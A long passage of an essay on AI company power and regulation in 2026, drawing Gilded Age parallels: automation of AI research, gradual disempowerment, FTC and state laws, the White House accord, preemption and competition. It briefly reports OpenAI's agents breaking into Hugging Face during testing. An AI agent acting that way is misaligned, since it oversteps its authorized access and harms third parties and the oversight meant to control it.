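Owning shares in the company lets employees quit without hardship, but it also means they lose money if a strike hurts the share price. Until May 2024, OpenAI employees who left risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after press reports.

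### If AI does the research

Companies have a strong incentive to automate the work of their most expensive employees. Stix and colleagues call AI researchers the scarcest and highest-value labor inside AI companies, and expect the companies that automate their work first to pull further ahead. Automation shortens T in the formula because a company whose AI systems can continue the work does not need to wait for new staff.

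In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs outside confirmation. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

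OpenAI uses a different measure. It announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, more than half still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

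Outside tests have had weaker results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Neither company's figures show a sustained doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, because they measure who does the work, not how fast the field advances. METR's estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic covers only well-defined tasks, and Epoch's index has risen steadily. OpenAI's plan to nearly double its workforce suggests that the companies closest to automating research still need many more people.

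Partial automation may increase the remaining researchers' leverage for a while. If Claude does a quarter of the work, each person's contribution supports a larger output, so losing that person does more damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden takeover, includes a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. If researchers' leverage follows the same path, it could be near its peak now and fall quickly once AI systems can do the remaining work. Staff who wait for a clearer reason to act might then find that their company no longer needs them.

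80,000 Hours extends the point to all large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. An organization of that size has to convince its workers that what it does is at least acceptable. A company that ran on AI systems could operate without winning that approval.

### When rulers need workers less

*The Intelligence Curse* applies this reasoning to governments. It argues that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because they bring in money as taxpayers and employees, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, the first reason disappears. Governments would then collect their revenue from AI companies and lose their incentive to pay for schools, safety nets and fair courts.

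The comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Many treat their people badly, but their records vary widely. *The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers felt. Their explanation supports the second reason for caring about people, which does not depend on their work.

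Norway is an encouraging exception, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that countries with fairly strong democracies before an oil discovery generally escaped the political damage. The United States would start from a similar position. But most Norwegians kept working in ordinary jobs after the discovery, and *The Intelligence Curse* warns that AI might not leave most people with such jobs.

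*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that states also need people to carry out orders. Officials can delay and soldiers can refuse, as the Pittsburgh militia did. The paper names taxes, the security forces and the legal system as areas where AI could end that need. This would require no plot, because each agency or company would only have to adopt tools that work better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

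Current data do not show that the US government can do without workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who track AI's effect on American jobs, found no widespread displacement in their August 2026 update, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. About 22 percent of US firms use AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes as a warning sign a government budget that starts to look like Norway's, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, which gets about 75 percent. In fiscal 2025, corporate income taxes supplied about 9 percent of US federal revenue, while taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied more than 80 percent.

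Forecasts of when this could change vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that it could automate all occupations only by 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

Supporters of the argument want governments to act while they still have a reason to. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models process. But the more a government relied on that tax, the closer it would come to being a rentier state. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related objection, that large payments to citizens would give the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

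### Retired voters, the unemployed and customers

Retired people are the best evidence that political power can last after someone stops working. People 65 or older make up nearly 22 percent of the EU's population and vote at higher rates than younger people, according to Tim Vlandas in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*. LSE (2023) reports that British governments have protected pensions while spending too little on social investment. If votes can protect the incomes of people who no longer work, they might do the same for everyone else.

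But workers' taxes pay for retirees' pensions, and many retirees have other resources. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Americans aged 70 to 74 own their homes, and that the share of American workers over 55 rose by 88 percent between 1979 and 2018. A 25-year-old who never found a first job would have few resources besides a vote, and unemployed people tend to vote less.

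Older voters might not help that 25-year-old much either. Vlandas finds that pensioners punish governments less for unemployment than low-skilled workers do, and an article in The Political Quarterly describes aging electorates that push governments to put low inflation ahead of growth. Such voters might tolerate AI-driven job losses as long as pensions were safe and prices stable. A reply in the same journal is more optimistic about older voters' motives. Four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, and only three in ten want more on pensions.

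In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares humanity after automation to a retired person, and says that societies have economic reasons, besides empathy, to respect retirees' property. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, argues in *Life after work* that people could live better on investments, rents and government transfers than they now do on wages. But the richest tenth of Americans own roughly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, so most people would depend on the transfers, and therefore on their votes to protect them.

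Mass unemployment could also lead to reform before labor lost its value. In the 1930s, when unemployment peaked at about a quarter of American workers in 1933, Congress created Social Security and protected the right to unionize. The depression of the 1890s did not lead to similar reforms. In 1894 Jacob Coxey led several hundred unemployed men to Washington to demand public works, and the police arrested him for walking on the Capitol lawn. Unemployment helped produce the large congressional majority behind the 1930s reforms but did not guarantee it. AI might also replace workers gradually, one age group or occupation at a time, so that no year is as bad as 1933.

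Companies lose sales when customers lose their wages, but no single company gains by keeping workers on so that they can shop elsewhere. Henry Ford doubled wages in 1914 more to reduce turnover than, as is often said, to let his workers buy his cars. In 1913 he had hired about 52,000 people to keep roughly 14,000 jobs filled. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that if workers lose their wages, production could shift toward what governments, companies and the very rich want, such as territory, energy or trips to Mars.

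That shift would ruin many large businesses first, and they would have their own money and lobbyists. In February 1933 Marriner Eccles, a Utah banker, told a Senate committee that business could not recover until ordinary people had money to spend. Franklin Roosevelt put him in charge of the Federal Reserve in 1934.

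## Laws and agencies that the first reformers lacked

Franklin Roosevelt put Eccles in charge of the Federal Reserve, a post that Congress had created two decades earlier. The reformers of the 1880s had almost no such institutions to work with. The Interstate Commerce Commission was the first federal agency created to regulate an industry. The reformers also had no federal antitrust law, no federal ban on corporate campaign gifts and, after a Civil War tax lapsed in 1872, no federal income tax. Congress passed a new income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down the next year.

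The courts also limited Congress's investigations and states' power to regulate business. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could not jail a man for refusing to answer its questions about a real estate pool, which left doubt about how far Congress could investigate private business. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The Court confirmed Congress's power to compel testimony in 1927 and accepted most economic regulation after 1937. Reformers who want to restrain AI companies start with all of these gains, but some have weakened.

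| What the reformers gained | Condition today |
|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Congress abolished it at the end of 1995, and a small board regulates what remains of railroad rates |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Still at work, but the president can now fire its members at will |
| Antitrust laws | In force, though big cases take many years |
| Federal income tax | In force; the corporate rate fell from 35 to 21 percent in 2018 |
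| Elected Senate | Unchanged |
| Ban on corporate campaign gifts | In force for gifts to candidates, while outside groups can spend without limit |
| Court acceptance of regulation | Broad after 1937, narrower again in recent years |

### Federal powers over AI companies

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business, and it can demand documents and answers. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) explains that under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act the commission can go to federal court if a company has not responded within 45 days. The FTC inherited its power to demand information from the Bureau of Corporations, which Congress created in 1903 to investigate big companies. The government sued Standard Oil six months after the bureau published its 1906 report on the company's secret freight rates.

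The FTC has less power to punish companies than to demand information from them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and must instead obtain an order and then catch the company violating it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, depended on an order from 2012. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously took away the commission's main way of making companies repay their customers. The FTC also cannot ban any practice it chooses. According to Arnold & Porter, the commission acknowledged in August 2026 that Congress had not let it ban personalized pricing outright, only the deceptive or unfair forms. The FTC could probably punish an AI company for false claims about safety, but it could not require a license to train a model.

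The Justice Department enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts alongside the FTC. It can sue to block a merger or break up a monopoly, and can prosecute price fixing as a crime. Neither law makes it illegal for a company to be large or to have influence over Congress.

Securities law applies to companies with publicly traded shares, which include Google's parent, Meta and, since November, Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI is preparing to list too. A listed company must publish accounts every quarter and disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Shareholders can sue over false statements. Investors in the 1890s had little of this protection. Henry Havemeyer, the president of the sugar trust, told a federal commission in 1899 that people who bought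 shares should look out for themselves. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so a company's hold over a government agency would appear in its filings only if it affected the business.

No federal statute requires frontier models to be tested or lets an agency stop their release. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but companies can decline, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these reviews work, because the government kept the procedure confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it.

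### What the states require

States have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level only the largest developers reach.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
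| What they must publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | A similar plan and reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also protects employees who report serious dangers. Neither state can stop a company from releasing a model, and the penalties are trivial for companies this large. Glaeser and Shleifer's model of subversion implies that small penalties can still work where violations are likely to be detected, but these laws depend heavily on companies reporting on themselves. Illinois has tried to fix that by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October 2026, California created a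 process for validating AI auditors.

State attorneys general can sue AI companies under existing laws. Every state has a consumer protection law, and many attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or safety. For decades, smokers who sued tobacco companies individually almost always lost. Mississippi's attorney general sued the companies in 1994, and by late 1998 they had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion.

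### The inquiries and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies. The inquiry began before OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by October 15, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

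About three months after the Hugging Face attack became public, the FTC was demanding documents, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. But a subpoena is an early step. In 2023 the commission sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security and handling of personal data, and no penalty has followed. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the commission has not said whether it has found any violation this time.

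Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and on October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued the company in their own state courts. The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety and of designing a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence and reinforces delusions. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI has defended its safety measures, which include parental controls. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims over children's safety.

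Some of the requested remedies go far beyond consumer protection. The Free Press Journal reports that the states want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. No state legislature has enacted anything so strict, and a judge may doubt that a law about misleading advertising allows it. But each of the eight suits gives a different set of judges a chance to decide, and OpenAI would have to win or settle every suit.

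The suits will also soon test whether enforcement survives a change of party. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Kansas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the new attorneys general continue the suits, OpenAI will have less reason to wait for a friendlier official.

Senators from both parties used Congress's power to ask questions in September, when they demanded information from OpenAI about the breach of an AI startup (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent 16 questions and called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the agents' behavior (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

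The chipmaker Nvidia has faced the toughest questioning so far. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met House leaders in a long closed session on December 1 and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 to explain how restricted chips had reached China. In between, Nvidia's general counsel testified to the House committees, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang admitted to the senators that he had not clearly seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics until recently.

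Companies can still stall congressional inquiries. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked SpaceX in October about restrictions on its satellite services in Ukraine, and he says the company failed to produce the records he wanted. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026) reports that he set a new deadline of January 4, 2027, when his party will control the Senate with 56 seats and be able to issue subpoenas. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

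### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised internal controls to keep its models from hacking or causing biological and chemical harm. Each also promised that an internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would test them, and an independent board committee would read the results.

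The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding," and it suggests only that writing the steps into law may make sense "over time." On December 3 the administration announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by December 31. The companies also said they "will aim to" have the board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

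Theodore Roosevelt made similar bargains. In 1905 U.S. Steel agreed to open its books to the Bureau of Corporations, on the understanding that officials would raise any problem privately before suing. International Harvester, which made farm machinery, got similar treatment in 1907. The bureau learned a great deal about both companies, and Roosevelt sued neither. Taft did not feel bound by these agreements, and his administration had sued both companies by the spring of 1912. Such agreements can therefore delay a remedy for as long as the president who made them stays in office.

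The accord could have some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it complied, the FTC could call that deceptive, as it has with broken privacy promises. But a company that promises only to "aim" for something can miss it without breaking the promise. The accord also commits the signers to meet regularly and set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, so the law that broke up Standard Oil could also discourage competitors from agreeing to be careful.

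### How the tools can fail

The federal government could remove the state laws through preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state law on the same subject. The industry has sought preemption several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC in response that the agency has no authority to preempt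 state law.

The privacy group has a strong legal argument, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law. In Utah, the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

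The same article shows that politicians can resist the tech industry without ending their careers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the tech industry had asked him to veto.

The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand and displacing only weaker ones, an approach called floor preemption. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed. Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents large tech companies, argues that businesses need consistent rules. In a debate, he gave the reasonable example that some state laws require a website to verify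 a user's age while others restrict the personal data it would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group also claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

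A weak federal law with strong preemption would be worse for reformers than no federal law. *Wabash* left interstate railroad traffic without any regulator in October 1886, and Congress created one within four months. A House discussion draft this year would have frozen state AI laws for three years.

The president's control over agencies is a newer weakness. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the firings by 6 to 3 and discarded nearly all of a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners, as The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. The reasoning affects more than two dozen agencies, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*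 (2026). If Congress created an AI regulator, the president could probably fire its members at will.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. His inquiry might still be vigorous, but an AI company that wanted to end it would need to persuade only Trump, who has shown that he will intervene for a favored executive. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation in November after he admitted an affair with a woman US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, then reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied them.

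Presidential control can also speed up enforcement. Roosevelt ordered the *Northern Securities* suit himself and needed no independent commission. A president elected in 2028 on a promise to restrain AI companies could redirect the FTC in the first week in office, without waiting for commissioners' terms to expire.

Judges may object when an agency uses an old statute to regulate AI. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The FTC would run into both rulings if it used its 1914 statute to regulate model training. It would also run into them if it tried to preempt state AI laws, so the limits on agencies do not always help the companies.

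Antitrust cases are slower than they were under Roosevelt. A 1903 law let the government appeal major cases directly from the trial court to the Supreme Court, but Congress ended most of these direct appeals in 1974. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The judge did not set remedies until September 2025, when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Google appealed. The FTC's case against Meta took almost five years and ended in defeat in November 2025. AI companies are growing so fast that the facts of a case would be out of date after five years. In that time, the companies can also use unlimited outside spending on elections to influence who runs the Justice Department.

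### Companies that ask for regulation

Business leaders in the Progressive Era sometimes asked for federal control. In 1906 the big meatpackers accepted federal inspection, partly because European governments distrusted American meat. They fought over the terms, and Congress made taxpayers pay for the inspectors and did not require dates on cans. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a House committee in 1911 that he would welcome government control, even over prices. His company was then facing a possible antitrust suit, which the government filed that October. He must have preferred a commission he could negotiate with to a judge who could break up the company. The railroads Kolko studied had a similar motive when they preferred one federal law to many state laws.

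On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

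The moat theory fits the existing state laws poorly. California and New York put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups have much less to comply with. If anything, the laws burden the companies asking for them, though not much, because the leading developers had published safety plans before any law required it. A company that supports such a law has to change little itself, while less careful rivals of its own size must meet the same requirements.

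A company's position on preemption is better evidence of its motive, because it shows what the company wants in exchange. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California safety bill. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a comparable European code or had an agreement with a federal testing body. A few weeks later Anthropic endorsed California's current law, before the governor signed it, and Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. Anthropic therefore has the better claim to sincerity, because it accepted a binding state rule when it could have held out for a weak federal one. OpenAI's record looks more like the railroads', although its position may have changed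 since the Hugging Face attack.

The pauses are also evidence of sincerity, because they delay the companies in a race. But a company that has already paused gains if the law makes its competitors pause too. Sincere concern and self-interest can lead to the same request, as they probably did for some of the meatpackers. For the public, the terms matter more than the motive: whether an agency could stop a company's own model, who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether stricter state laws stay in force.

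### Law and will

The history of the Sherman Act suggests that a lack of will to enforce the law held reformers back more than a lack of law. Congress passed the Act in July 1890, but the government did not sue to dissolve Standard Oil until November 1906, more than 16 years later. The case then took four and a half years. One of the Act's first serious uses was against the Pullman strikers, when Attorney General Olney cited it in seeking a court order. Roosevelt's three predecessors brought 18 antitrust cases in total, and his administration brought 44. The law worked quickly when a president was willing to use it. The Supreme Court ruled against Northern Securities 28 months after Hill and Morgan formed the company.

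Railroad rates are the main counterexample, because the Interstate Commerce Commission was willing to set them long before Congress gave it the power.

Old laws cover some of the harms AI companies can cause, but not others. Where they do apply, as when a company deceives parents or hides a serious incident from investors, officials can act at once. The FTC's subpoenas and the states' suits came within months of the events that provoked them, or at the latest within four years of ChatGPT's release. The remaining delay is mostly the time that courts take, plus any that a reluctant president adds.

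On the dangers of frontier models that worry people most, federal officials are in a position closer to that of the railroad commissioners before 1906. They can ask to test a model, but the company can decline. Voters have now created more political will to regulate AI than at any time since ChatGPT appeared, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. The new Congress can hold hearings, but a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and has to get past Trump's veto. Unless Trump changes his mind or Republicans break with him in large numbers, a federal law that binds AI companies against their wishes is unlikely before 2029, so the states will have to do most of the regulating until then.

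## Competitors, outside investors and physical plant

Even without a federal law to restrain them, AI companies depend on others to grow. Their customers can switch to a rival, their investors can lose patience, and neighbors can object to their buildings. Gilded Age companies had some of the same weaknesses.

### How long a leader stays ahead

Standard Oil led American refining from the 1870s until its breakup. New oil fields reduced its share, but no rival passed it. Railroads consolidated too, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

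The lead in AI has been far less secure. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Business spending has shifted too. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, up from 12 percent two years earlier, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50 to 27 percent.

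The number of changes in the lead makes the market look more open than it is. Some of the leads were small, and the same few companies kept regaining them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name only four companies that could claim the best model in recent years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Four companies that take turns leading could still dominate everyone else, much as the seven railroad groups did.

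Open-weight models are a second source of competition. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about a year, and a year later it put the average lag at about three months. Goldstein and Salib use six months. These estimates rest on benchmark scores, which developers can train for, so the lag in everyday work is probably longer. Even so, a company that develops a new ability has only a short time to charge a monopoly price for it. Standard Oil's rivals had no comparable way to copy its refineries. But this check depends on developers, many of them Chinese, who could stop giving their models away.

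### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. A railroad between two small towns is one example, because a second track would cost as much as the first and carry no new freight. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little. More users also supply more data, which can make the next model better and attract more users.

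Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with railroads fails because training a model costs too little, relative to the size of the market, to keep competitors out. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running ChatGPT for its users at perhaps $5 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a parallel line two years later for an eighth of the price. And because ability rises slowly with computing power, a company can spend far less than the leader and still build a model nearly as good. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million to train a model that clearly outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100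 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research before the final training run. They accept this, but point out that anyone can now copy the method.

User data plays a limited role in AI development. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, so good problems are the scarce resource. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter people.

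This is a good account of the market so far, but it assumes that followers can keep learning from leaders. If a company kept its best model to itself and used it to speed up its own research, the lag could grow instead of shrinking. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is a close reading of the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to do something like this, which the filing calls "closing the loop." Nobody has shown that the loop works well enough to leave rivals behind.

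Companies can also have political power without a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, about 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today. Competition holds their profits to about 1 percent of sales and wealth inequality falls, but Goldstein and Salib still call the companies "immensely powerful." Governments might depend on them as heavily as on a monopolist.

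That matters for their policy advice, which is to do nothing about market power in AI for now, even if it appears. They reason that some extra profit encourages innovation and that rivals soon compete it away. Their argument is about prices and product quality, but Senator John Sherman also wanted his Act because he thought a country that would not accept a king should not accept one over its necessities. Cheaper AI would not address that concern.

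### Competitors that own parts of one another

Around 1900 the Pennsylvania Railroad and the New York Central found a way to stop price wars without merging. They bought large minority stakes in competing lines such as the Baltimore and Ohio and put their own people on the boards, so that fewer railroads would gain by cutting rates. Railroad managers called this a "community of interest."

Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that AI companies now have something similar. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on the investors' computers. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, can use its technology until 2032 and receives part of its revenue until 2030. Emails released during the trial between Musk and OpenAI show that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that a breakthrough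 was near. His worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and then share a big innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Sharma concludes that the stakes and contracts create only the appearance of competition.

Anthropic has similar ties. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of its stock, valued at the price of its November share sale (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

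Goldstein and Salib briefly reply that new companies have always raised money from older, successful ones. They add that Microsoft does not control OpenAI and quarrels with it about as often as it cooperates.

The stakes alone probably do little to weaken competition. Google owns roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so if it took a dollar of profit from Anthropic, it would lose about ten cents through its shares and still be about 90 cents ahead. The shares also bring little control, since Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes.

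Dependence on a competitor's computers is a more serious problem. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, calculates that about 81 percent of OpenAI's direct cost of providing its services went to Microsoft. A cloud company in that position could raise prices or sell its own models on better terms. Kshirsagar therefore describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners in coalitions led by the cloud companies. That description fit OpenAI in 2025, but Anthropic buys computing power from several competing suppliers and has since raised a great deal of money.

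Antitrust law can apply to partial ownership. Du Pont, the chemical company, bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government did not sue until 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the purchase violated the Clayton Act.

### When competitors want the same thing

Competition protects the public from entrenchment when rivals oppose one another's requests to government, as the companies' rival super PACs did in 2026. It also gave the Pentagon the other suppliers it needed to replace Anthropic. But competitors can also ask government for the same thing. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires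 Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thinks the American AI companies want to stop fighting one another and have the government protect them from China, and that warning about superintelligence lets them ask for both. He is guessing at their motives, and their costly pauses in training are evidence against his guess. But a regulator run by the companies could serve those ends even if its founders were sincere. Brokerages pay for their own regulator, FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule it. Without a similar agency above it, an AI version would let the largest companies write rules for their smaller competitors.

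Competition also pushes companies to move faster than they think wise. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure each system is safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

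The filing is probably the better guide, because shareholders can sue over false statements in it. If the lead changes every seven weeks on average, a leading company that pauses for two months can expect to lose its lead. Standard Oil had no rival that could put it under this kind of pressure, but railroads did, and they often built lines ahead of demand to stop a competitor from taking the route.

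### What the losses and the filings show

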